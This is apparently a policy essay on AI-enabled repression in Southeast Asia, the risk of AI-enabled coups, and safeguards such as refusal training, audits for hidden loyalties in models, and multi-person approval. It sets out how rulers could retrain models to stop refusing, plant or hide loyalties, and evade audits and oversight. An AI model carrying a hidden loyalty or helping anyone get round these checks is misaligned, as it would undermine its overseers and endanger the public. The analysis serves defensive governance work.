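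The Philippines has blocked particular publications. In June 2022 the outgoing national security adviser, Hermogenes Esperon, used an anti-terrorism law to request blocks on 28 websites with alleged links to communist rebels, according to EngageMedia's *Reports*. One of them, the news site Bulatlat, went to court, and that August a judge ordered the regulator to unblock it. Again, no AI was involved. The court acted faster than the one in Indonesia, but its order covered only Bulatlat.

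### Cameras in Malaysia, Cambodia and Laos

The region's governments buy facial recognition more openly than any other form of AI. VietnamPlus' *Malaysia rolls out facial recognition for 10,000 cameras in capital* (2026) reports that Kuala Lumpur has upgraded every camera in its network. *Cambodia Deploys 487 AI-Powered Cameras in Phnom Penh* (2026), from the state news agency AKP, reports that the city's new system recognises faces and number plates, received funding from a regional programme led by China, and was already on. But Kampuchea Thmey's *Phnom Penh to deploy facial recognition cameras under new security project* (2026) describes the same day's ceremony as the signing of an agreement to install the system.

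These numbers are more informative relative to population. The table also includes Hanoi, based on the figure in DTiNews' *Hanoi to install more than 24,000 AI cameras in 2026*.

| City | AI cameras | Cameras per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 10,000 | About 5 |
| Hanoi | More than 24,000 planned | About 3 |
| Phnom Penh | 487 | About 0.2 |

The capital of a democracy therefore has about 25 times as many of these cameras per person as the capital of Cambodia, though the Cambodian figure covers only one project.

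The Malaysian government presents its cameras as a tool for security and city management, and there is no documented case of police using them against its critics. The main protection against such use is political, since voters have removed governments and newspapers can report on the police. The law offers less protection because the data-protection act does not bind the federal or state governments.

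Malaysia's protection of its own citizens also does little for foreigners. Nuon Toeun, a Cambodian woman living in Malaysia, criticised Cambodia's leaders on social media. Malaysia deported her after Cambodia asked it to, and in April 2025 a Cambodian court sentenced her to two years in prison. Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* counts 126 physical attacks, detentions, deportations and similar acts against exiles worldwide that year, and attributes most of them to cooperation among governments in Southeast Asia and in East Africa.

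Laos is a clearer case of surveillance without checks. Its security ministry signed an agreement with the Chinese company Hytera and a local partner to expand the camera network in the capital, Vientiane, with two main control centres and 19 smaller ones. The Laotian Times gives rising crime as the reason. Vientiane Times' *Ministry To Increase CCTV Camera Coverage In City* adds that the cameras will help police deal with "anti-social elements", a term vague enough to include protesters. Neither report mentions AI or names anyone the police have caught. Laos has one legal party, no independent courts and hardly any independent press, so abuse could easily go unreported.

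Vietnam, like China, is helping Laos. Its government and police ministry are paying for a Lao citizen database and digital identity cards, according to the Vientiane Times (2025). In December 2025 Vietnam's minister of public security attended the groundbreaking for a command centre at the Lao security ministry (Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security, *Minister Luong Tam Quang attends groundbreaking ceremony for Security Command Center*, 2025). Three months later a Lao official asked Hanoi's police to share their experience with surveillance cameras, according to the Vietnamese military's daily, People's Army Newspaper (2026).

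Vietnam can therefore share its methods for organising police data even though it depends on foreign technology. If Laos connects its cameras to the new database, it will have the two most important parts of a system for identifying a stranger in a crowd.

### Spyware and face scans in Thailand

In July 2022 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab and two Thai organisations reported that the phones of at least 30 people in Thailand had been infected with Pegasus, the Israeli spyware that Polish agencies had used on an opposition politician. The victims included activists, academics and lawyers, many of whom had joined or supported the 2020 and 2021 protests for democracy and reform of the monarchy. Some infections required no action by the phone's owner.

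Pegasus breaks into phones by exploiting software flaws, which doesn't require AI. Its operators choose each target in advance, so the calibration dilemma doesn't arise. AI would mainly help afterwards, by reading what the spyware collects.

Citizen Lab did not conclusively identify the operator, but Pegasus's maker says it sells only to governments, and the infections coincided with political events. A Thai minister told parliament that the state used such software in security and drug cases, then said he had not meant his own ministry. One of the activists, Jatupat Boonpattararaksa, sued the maker, but a Bangkok court dismissed the case in November 2024 because it found too little proof that the spyware had infected his phone. Apple's warnings to its customers had first alerted the victims, so a foreign company did more to expose the spying than any Thai institution.

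The Thai army has used facial recognition more widely in the far south, where Malay Muslim separatists have fought the government since 2004. In 2019 it required mobile phone users there, but not elsewhere in Thailand, to re-register their SIM cards with a face scan. The army argued that this would help it catch insurgents who set off bombs by phone. People who did not comply lost their mobile service the next year. Martial law and emergency decrees gave the army wide powers in the region, and neither the courts nor parliament stopped the scheme.

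The army had a real security reason for this, because phone-triggered bombs had killed many people. But it treated everyone in a mostly Muslim region as a possible suspect. As in Papua, the government subjected a minority at the edge of the country to a measure it did not try in the capital.

### Police access to data in Singapore

During the pandemic, Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app and a wearable token that used Bluetooth to record which people had been near one another. Ministers promised to use the data only to trace infections. In January 2021, when almost 80% of residents had joined, the government told parliament that police could also demand the data in criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case.

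The announcement caused unusually strong public criticism. Within a month, parliament passed a law that allowed police access only for seven categories of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism. The system did not involve AI, and there is no sign that police used it against political opponents.

Singapore's government placed this limit on itself. The People's Action Party, which has ruled since 1959, had a large majority in the parliament that passed the law. It needed people to keep carrying the token, so it had a practical reason to restore their trust. A ruling party can remove such a limit whenever it wants, but this one came quickly and covered everybody, whereas the Indonesian and Philippine rulings came after the damage or helped only the people who sued.

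Singapore's government also has less need for blunt technical controls. Its ministers can order websites to publish corrections under a 2019 law against online falsehoods, and its leaders have won defamation suits against opponents. A government may therefore rarely use internet controls because its other methods of control work well.

### Influence campaigns in the Philippines

Politicians in the Philippines are known for paying people to run fake accounts that spread propaganda. In September 2020 Facebook removed just over 100 accounts and pages that it linked to people in the Philippine military and police. The accounts and pages posted about domestic politics and attacked communists, youth activists and the opposition. As far as anyone knows, people rather than AI wrote the posts. An American company had again acted as the check, and President Duterte responded by publicly questioning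 whether Facebook should be allowed to operate in the country.

Government use of online harassment and fake accounts is spreading in Southeast Asia. In July 2024 a Cambodian news site published evidence that the country's army had organised the online harassment of independent media, one reason Freedom House lowered Cambodia's score. A commentary on Maria Ressa's Nobel prize describes fake accounts run by Thailand's army. Governments can do this with cheap labour, so AI would save them less money in Southeast Asia than in richer countries.

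A Philippine case does involve a frontier language model. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in Manila. The company had used the model to analyse political posts and write large numbers of short comments in English and Tagalog for TikTok and Facebook. The comments praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and attacked Vice President Sara Duterte. OpenAI did not report that the government had ordered the work, and Duterte, the main target, was one of the most powerful politicians in the country.

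That is propaganda rather than repression. There is no documented case of a Southeast Asian government using a frontier language model to identify, censor or arrest its critics. Such use could easily stay hidden, especially if police ran an open-weight model on their own machines. The lack of cases is therefore stronger evidence against such use of hosted American models than against such use of Chinese models that anyone can download.

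### Technology, rulers or institutions

Technology may cause repression, repressive rulers may be more likely to buy technology, or institutions may determine how governments use it. These explanations could all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

Technology does not seem to be the main cause of repression in Southeast Asia. If it were, the best-equipped governments should be the most repressive, and repression should grow after they buy new equipment. Singapore has high capacity but few of the harshest internet controls. Myanmar is stronger evidence, because the army took over an elected government's surveillance systems in the 2021 coup and used the same equipment differently. Technology still affects how well a repressive government succeeds. Myanmar's army, for example, wanted to stop people using VPNs before it had equipment that could block them nationwide.

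The idea that repressive rulers buy more technology fits Myanmar well, since its army spent scarce money on an advanced firewall during a civil war. But it can't explain why Kuala Lumpur has far more AI cameras per person than Phnom Penh. Wealth and ordinary crime also create demand, which is consistent with trade data from Beraja and colleagues showing that mature democracies bought the most surveillance AI.

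The kind of technology a government chooses may reveal its aims more clearly than the amount. Police can use cameras to catch car thieves as well as protesters, so many kinds of government want them. A firewall that blocks VPNs nationwide, or a gateway that carries all of a country's internet traffic, is much more useful for controlling information than for fighting crime. The two governments that have bought or planned these systems, Myanmar's and Cambodia's, both treat opposition as a crime.

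The case for institutions rests on what happened after governments acted. Judges ruled against the authorities in Indonesia and the Philippines, and no comparable ruling is known in Cambodia, Laos, Vietnam or Myanmar. Hamzawy (2026), in *Governance Compared*, a Carnegie Endowment paper written with Sarah Yerkes and Natalie Triche, rates four of the countries on both democracy and the quality of government:

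| Country | Regime | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Moderately democratic | Moderately effective |
| Philippines | Weakly democratic | Moderately effective |
| Thailand | Moderately autocratic | Ineffective |
| Vietnam | Strongly autocratic | Moderately effective |

The paper presents its case studies as support for democracy, but it rates Vietnam level with Indonesia and the Philippines on governance. Thomas Pepinsky, writing for Brookings (2020), found little evidence that the region's more democratic countries are better governed. An effective administration is not necessarily restrained in its use of surveillance. Vietnam's officials are competent enough to link a hundred million identity records to phone numbers, and no court can stop them. Thailand's weaker administration did not prevent the use of Pegasus, because purchased spyware needs only a few trained operators.

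Elections do not guarantee restraint either. Gutoman (2026), in *Philippines’ human rights record worse than average in Southeast Asia*, reports that the Philippines and Indonesia both scored 4.6 out of 10 for safety from the state, which covers arbitrary arrest, torture, disappearances and killings by officials. Shawn Crispin of the Committee to Protect Journalists told DW in *Is internet freedom slipping away in Southeast Asia?* (2024) that even the nominal democracies were putting online control ahead of online freedom. Global Voices' *How China’s model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia* (2025) describes Chinese training programmes that helped normalise surveillance technology and similar rules in Indonesia.

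A ban meant to protect children may soon test Indonesia's institutions again. In March 2026 the country barred children under 16 from social media platforms it considers high-risk, and platforms had deleted about 4.7 million accounts by June. Vesteinsson notes that platforms can check ages by analysing a photo of the user's face or asking for an identity document, and that Indonesia has been slow to put its data-protection law into effect. A later government might want to use the records from these checks to identify anonymous adults, and a working data-protection law would make that harder.

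Institutions explain how governments use technology better than they explain what governments buy, and Singapore is the main exception. Its voters have never changed the government and its courts rarely rule against ministers on political questions, but it limited police access to data from TraceTogether, its COVID-19 contact-tracing program. The ruling party's political security and self-interest explain this better than formal checks do. The party expects to win the next election and the economy depends on foreign companies, so it has little reason to shut down the internet. Its restraint might not last if its power were seriously threatened, which has not happened since Singapore acquired its present technology.

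Eleven countries are too few to separate these causes statistically, especially since the countries differ in wealth, war and history as well as institutions. The Myanmar coup is the strongest evidence because the ruler changed while the equipment stayed the same.

### Whether AI-enabled coups would start in countries that buy AI

Some people who worry about AI-enabled coups expect the first one to happen in a country that uses frontier AI but doesn't build it. Courts and legislatures are often weaker in such countries, and a developer's rules may protect only people in its own country, as Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance protected only Americans. A foreign government or company might also help a friendly faction take power in exchange for minerals, market access or an alliance.

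There are precedents for outside help in gaining or keeping power. The United States organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected government in 1954, after a land reform hurt the American-owned United Fruit Company. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on opposition politicians, which Huawei denied. Neither case involved AI that replaced the people a ruler needed.

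Southeast Asia gives some support to the prediction because coups happen there. Thailand's army seized power in 2014 and Myanmar's in 2021. Suppose 100 countries buy AI and each has a 1% chance of a coup in any year. If AI were decisive in only one of every 20 coups, there would be an AI-enabled coup about every 20 years. If the United States and China each had a 0.1% chance of a coup in any year, and AI were decisive every time, there would be one about every 500 years. On these invented figures, the first AI-enabled coup would be 25 times as likely to happen in a country that buys AI as in the United States or China.

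But AI helps coup plotters least where coups are already easy. In 2014 Thailand's army chief invited the country's political leaders to talks at an army club and had soldiers detain them there. He didn't need software to do this because the army was willing to obey him. Myanmar's generals also took the capital easily, but doctors, teachers and civil servants then refused to work for them. AI that could do those jobs did not exist, but it would have helped the generals more than AI that helped plan the coup.

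Access is another weakness in the prediction. Several of the routes Davidson and colleagues describe require a large lead in AI or control over how developers train it. A Thai or Cambodian general can buy or download only what his rivals can also get, and a foreign supplier might cut him off. An officer inside a frontier country's AI project would face stronger courts but could have models that no one else has. The United States can't count on its checks staying as strong as they were, given how far V-Dem's measure of congressional constraints fell in 2025.

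The prediction is therefore plausible for ordinary coups and for elected leaders who use AI to weaken their opponents gradually. The pro-Marcos comments in the Philippines are a small example of a tool such a leader could use. The prediction is much less convincing for a coup in which machines replace soldiers, unless a foreign power supplies both the machines and the models. No coup anywhere has yet depended on AI.

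## Whether to concentrate AI or spread it, and how to limit its holders

If one well-guarded project held all the most advanced AI, thieves would have a single target and no domestic competition would tempt the project to cut corners on safety. But anyone who captured the project would have AI that nobody else could match. If many companies and governments held similar AI, they could expose and resist one another, but each would be another target for thieves and another possible source of disaster.

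Suppose that over ten years each holder has a 5% chance of having its model stolen and a 5% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to seize power. With five equal holders instead of one, the chance of at least one theft rises from 5% to about 23%. But if a would-be ruler needs to control at least three of the five, the chance of that happening falls from 5% to about 0.1%.

The 0.1% figure is correct only if each holder's risk of capture is independent of the others'. But a president could use the same law against all five companies at once. If there were a 4% chance of that, having five holders instead of one would lower the risk of capture only from 5% to a little over 4%. Competition between companies therefore gives little protection against a government that can command them all.

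### One state-led or international project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has since called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). Others want public ownership to take power away from companies. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) urges the American left to support seizing the AI companies, which the essay describes as a dangerous enterprise embedding itself in the security state. Italy's Five Star Movement wants state-run AI for public institutions, though Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that private European companies could also keep data under national control.

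Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the most detailed comparison of one project with several. Pooling Western chips might give the United States a larger lead over China, which the country could use to slow down and work on safety before building superhuman AI. A single project would have no Western competitor, and the government could protect it from spies as it protects its own secrets.

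Forethought doubts that these benefits would be large. China might pool its own chips and try harder to steal the model. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, however far ahead it was. The project might grow so big that it had more staff and buildings to protect than several separate companies would have.

The main drawback of a single project is that it concentrates power. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover a hidden loyalty. The project would also have no commercial reason to sell its best models, unlike a company with competitors, which has to keep selling good products to survive. Its founders could require it to let many companies adapt and sell the models, but a later leader could drop that policy.

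Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good. This depends partly on its researchers' estimate that misaligned AI has less than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is 50%, and that a single project would greatly reduce it, could reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship. Forethought also assumes that the US government could protect several companies from theft. If it couldn't, thieves would only need to break into the weakest one.

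*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) takes no side, but warns that a careless project could harm national security more than leaving development to companies. It also points out that by monopolising the necessary chips, a project could in effect ban frontier training everywhere else. This would make reckless competition less likely, but would also prevent anyone from building a rival model to check the government's.

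Several allied governments could run the project together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a US-led alliance less secure against theft than a national project but more secure than a company, and warns that a government could use a national project to undermine democracy. Allies could object to such misuse, but their objections might have little effect if all the chips and model weights were in the United States. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against other countries without each other's consent. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research.

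A worldwide project would remove foreign rivals as well as domestic ones. Caplan, who estimated the risk of a lasting totalitarian world government, warned on Econlib (2008) that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the justification for creating one. The founders of a world AI authority might want to prevent a catastrophe, but a later leader could use its inspectors and chips for repression, and people would have no other country to flee to.

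The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives more weight to the catastrophes such an authority might prevent. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he argues that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many threats to civilisation, such as a technology that let one person kill billions by starting a pandemic. He also discusses the dangers of surveillance, and thinks the case for it depends on how likely such technologies are. In 2008 Caplan thought nuclear war was the only other global catastrophe that gave reason for concern. Someone who considers AI itself a serious threat could accept Caplan's warning about world government without agreeing that it is the greater danger.

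### Several developers under public oversight

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants several developers to compete under binding rules. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft, which need technical tests before they can carry passengers. A government agency would require tests and audits of each model, and could block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

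Competition between AI developers can improve safety as well as spread power. Companies have reason to look for dangerous flaws in one another's models, and customers can leave a developer whose model works against their interests. To stop one developer from getting too far ahead, Forethought also suggests that regulators could require the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power.

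Competition can also encourage recklessness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone because any one of several developers can release a dangerous technology. National regulators can restrain domestic companies but have less control over foreign ones. Officials who fear falling behind a rival country might even accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI.

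*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether governments need to race to build AGI. The case for racing depends on two assumptions, that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage and that other countries are trying to build it quickly. If China isn't rushing, the United States has less reason to rush. But American officials may not know what China is planning, and if they start racing, China may decide it has to race too.

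People who favour several developers also disagree about who should oversee them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself, especially when Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. The joint commitment that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on 29 September was voluntary. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues instead for public licences, independent tests and a legal power to stop dangerous development.

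Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, opposes both government ownership and tests before release. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that he prefers to enforce existing laws when products cause harm, and suspects that some people are spreading fear of AI in ways that could help established companies. Enforcing laws only after harm would give officials less power over releases, but it could come too late if someone used a model to seize the government. If an agency can block models, future governments will inherit that power. It would be safer with published standards and a quick right of appeal than under the secret American arrangements of 2026.

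### Open release

Supporters of open release want anyone to be able to download and modify the best models. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has long argued that open models prevent a few companies from controlling what people can learn through AI. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) raises a related concern that a handful of companies might build AGI around moral views that most people it affects do not share.

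Open models could also help people resist an authoritarian government. An opposition party could use one without relying on a supplier that the government might pressure. Universities could inspect the weights for hidden loyalties. A ruler could not take the model away from everyone who had downloaded it.

Open release gives everyone the same model, but a government with more chips and data can still do more with it. If a government had 10,000 chips and an opposition party had ten, the government could run 1,000 times as many copies. It could also give the model police records that the opposition would not have. Open release therefore helps more against a ruler who relies on having a better model than against one who relies on having more chips, weapons and data.

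The main objection is that open release would arm criminals and terrorists too. Suppose a million people had copies of a future model that could help someone start a pandemic. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it to start one in a given year, the chance of at least one such attack that year would be about 63%.

Davidson and colleagues suggest different access rules for different capabilities. Developers could share AI that gives political and strategic advice with the public, but give hacking capabilities first to people who secure important systems. Several government bodies would oversee military capabilities without making them public. This approach would give opponents some of the benefits of open release. However, it requires models that are good at strategy but not at hacking or weapons design, and such models may be hard to build.

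### A halt to superhuman AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for an international ban on building superhuman AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mainly fear that such AI would kill everyone, whoever built it. A successful ban would also help prevent coups that depend on superhuman AI, because nobody would have it.

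Amodei proposes something weaker. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains how this would work:

1. Each developer gives a permanent team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
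3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Governments could also use that time to set up checks against coups.

International agreement on an AI slowdown looks difficult. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea and that China's state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei also supports restricting China's access to advanced chips, which gives Beijing a reason to suspect that the United States would use a slowdown to stay ahead.

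A lasting ban would need inspectors who could find large collections of chips and officials who could shut them down. Caplan's warning applies to these inspectors and officials too, since a ruler could use inspections as an excuse to close an opponent's data centre. Exempting armies or intelligence agencies would be worse, because only governments would then have advanced AI. A ban would also do little about existing surveillance, because cameras and models that scan messages do not need superhuman AI.

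Forethought argues that how well AI projects are run matters more than whether there is one or several. An accountable national project could be safer than five companies that all obey the president, and a treaty with honest inspectors could be safer than either. Safety therefore depends largely on what prevents the people in charge from misusing AI.

### Six limits on the people in charge

Most of the limits below come from Davidson and colleagues, who proposed them for democracies. Some protect against a disloyal supplier and others against the head of state.

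#### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The developer can train the model on a *model spec*, a set of rules like Claude's constitution. The rules could forbid the model from helping with a coup, adding hidden loyalties to other models, or getting around security. Independent teams then try to make the model break these rules.

A single request may reveal little, since a plan to replace election officials could consist of 50 tasks that all look like ordinary office work. Developers would therefore need to keep records and look for patterns across many sessions. Davidson and colleagues consider a simpler rule for autonomous weapons, under which they must never fire on the country's own citizens. Amodei has also proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

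The developer has to enforce these rules, and a legislature can require them. A determined ruler could demand a version that never refuses, retrain an open-weight model or change the law to make the order legal. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers avoid making unrestricted versions, or let staff use them only with several people's approval. The ruler would then have to persuade engineers to build one, and some might refuse or warn the public.

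#### Access for legislatures, courts and the opposition

If a president can ask AI to find weaknesses in the constitution, the people who defend the constitution need equally good AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving trusted outsiders the same access to AI as the head of state and the developer's executives. These outsiders could include legislators from several parties, auditors, journalists and academics. If a capability is too dangerous to share, the outsiders could at least read records of how officials use it.

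One of Amodei's proposals is to give people a right to AI assistance when the government takes action against them. Someone accused of tax fraud by an automated system could then use AI to check the evidence.

Developers can give courts and opposition parties access to advanced AI, but legislatures would have to guarantee that access and pay for enough computing power. A ruler could cut that budget, classify the newest model or leave opponents with an older one. The ruler could also leave their access in place and monitor the questions they ask, which might reveal the opposition's whole strategy. Courts and opposition parties need accounts that the executive cannot inspect, or models that run on their own machines.

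#### Several suppliers for critical systems

An army could buy its drones from several companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's product would not affect every drone. The companies would also need to use AI models from different developers. If they all relied on the same AI to design and fly their drones, the army would still depend on one developer.

When they approve contracts, procurement officials and legislative committees can enforce a requirement that the government buy AI from several suppliers. A ruler can evade it by declaring a supplier a security risk, encouraging mergers or making every supplier accept the same instructions. Having several suppliers protects the public from a company that wants to seize power, but not much from a commander who controls all the weapons they supply.

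#### Approval by more than one person

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Gibbons notes that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. Davidson and colleagues suggest two similar arrangements for autonomous weapons. In the first, each officer could command only a small group of weapons, so a large operation would need many officers. In the second, a large group of weapons could act together only after several senior people approved, and a court could veto unlawful orders.

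If each of five officials has an 80% chance of approving an illegal order, independently of the others, the order will pass about 94% of the time when three approvals are required and about 33% of the time when all five are. But requiring all five also lets one official block a legitimate order during an invasion.

Engineers can build the requirement into the weapons' controls, and the legislature can decide who appoints the officials. The ruler's easiest response is to replace anyone who refuses. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned, but the next official in line obeyed. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that the legislature approve removals as well as appointments.

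#### Audits for hidden loyalties

Ordinary tests can miss an AI model's hidden loyalty. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The team that could only question the model failed, while the teams that could study its training data succeeded.

Auditors therefore need the model, its training data and its training code. Once they have approved the model, they can compute a *hash* of its weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. Storing copies of the hash in several places would let people check that an army was using the approved model. Dividing the training work between teams would also make it harder for one person to secretly build a loyalty into the model.

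Amodei's permanent evaluators could do some of this work, but they would need a legal right to stay even if the developer or the government wanted them gone. A ruler could remove them on security grounds or hire friendlier auditors. An audit can reveal that a model secretly obeys the ruler, but it provides no protection if the ruler makes that obedience a legal requirement.

#### Conditions on sales to foreign governments

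A supplier can forbid a foreign government from using its AI against journalists or opponents, and can enforce this most easily if it hosts the model itself. Amodei proposes that democracies share chip supply chains and deny adversaries access. However, a friendly government might also repress its people, so such a coalition would need rules about how buyers treat their citizens as well as about which countries are allies.

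The company and its government have to enforce the conditions of a sale. A buyer can try to avoid them by looking for another supplier, going through a reseller or downloading an open-weight model. The conditions are easier to enforce when the buyer will need something later, such as chips, repairs or the next model. The exporting government can also weaken them if it wants a military base or a trade agreement.

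### Three situations

The table shows how well each limit would protect the public if it were in place before the ruler tried to remove it.

| Limit | Elected leader set on staying in power | One-party state with its own data centre | Junta that buys from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI refuses unlawful orders | Strong against a clearly illegal order, weak against lawful harassment | Weak, since the party controls the law and the model | Strong only for models on the supplier's machines |
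| Access for other institutions | Strong while they remain independent | Almost none | None inside the junta's territory |
| Several suppliers | Some, mostly against a disloyal company | None, though it protects the party | None, though it protects the junta |
| Approval by several people | Strong until the leader replaces them | Some, against one-man rule | Some, against one general |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Strong if auditors keep full access | None, though they protect the party | None, though they protect the junta |
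| Conditions on foreign sales | None for AI made at home | Some, for future chips | Some, if the main suppliers cooperate |

#### An elected leader

Suppose a country with frontier AI companies has a president who has 18 months left in office and cannot legally run again. An order to arrest the legislature would be illegal, and a well-trained model would refuse to help. But the president may be able to lawfully order tax audits of every opposition donor, and AI could carry them out without any official having to decide whether they were fair. Refusal training would do little to stop these audits, but legislators with access to the tax agency's records could discover that only one party's donors were being audited.

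The president could respond by firing auditors, excluding suppliers or classifying the tax agency's model. Each step could help opponents notice the next one. Even if opponents lost some court cases, delaying the plan until the election might be enough. Davidson and colleagues also argue that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw an easy opportunity, so even limits that a leader could eventually remove might prevent an attempt.

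Shared access and approval by several people would probably protect the country longest, because some of those involved do not owe their jobs to the president. Opposition legislators have a strong reason to keep their access, and a company has a financial reason to keep selling to many customers. But if the president's party controls the legislature and backs the plan, it can legally repeal the rules. The public would then depend on the courts, on employees who refuse to cooperate, and on the next election being fair.

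#### A one-party state

A ruling party could run an open-weight model in a data centre operated by its police, in a country where judges belong to the party and there is no legal opposition to share the model with. The party's engineers could train the model to stop refusing requests to track dissidents, and no foreign company could shut it down.

Other governments can still restrict chip sales and repairs, which might slow the party's plans to build something larger, but they can't do much about the chips it already has. Those chips may be all it ever needs if it only wants to read messages and search police records.

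The party's leaders might choose some of the limits to protect themselves. Members of a ruling committee could require several people to approve any search of officials' private data, to keep the general secretary from using it against them. The rule could prevent one person from taking over the party, but it would not protect a blogger whom the whole committee wanted to imprison. The committee could also audit foreign models for hidden loyalties. Good audits could make the regime more secure by removing weaknesses that a foreign enemy or a rebellious engineer might exploit.

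#### A junta that buys from abroad

A junta, a group of officers who have taken power by force, may have no AI developers and few advanced chips. If it rents a model to plan raids on villages, the supplier can build in refusals that the junta's engineers cannot remove, and can close the account. The people who enforce these limits are beyond the reach of the junta's police, so they are safe from arrest, but the villagers also cannot vote them out or take them to court.

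This protection covers only part of what the junta needs. The junta can still search seized phones with an open-weight model on a few chips, and buy cameras from a company that doesn't object to repression. Having several suppliers could protect an elected government from a coup by one company, but it would help keep the junta in power by making it harder to cut off.

Foreign governments have the most influence before they deliver anything the junta can keep. They could refuse to sell weapons that work without an outside connection and allow only hosted services that the supplier can stop. The junta might reject those terms, since a foreign company could then disable its army mid-battle. If it did, it would have to keep using soldiers for that work or find a supplier willing to hand over full control.
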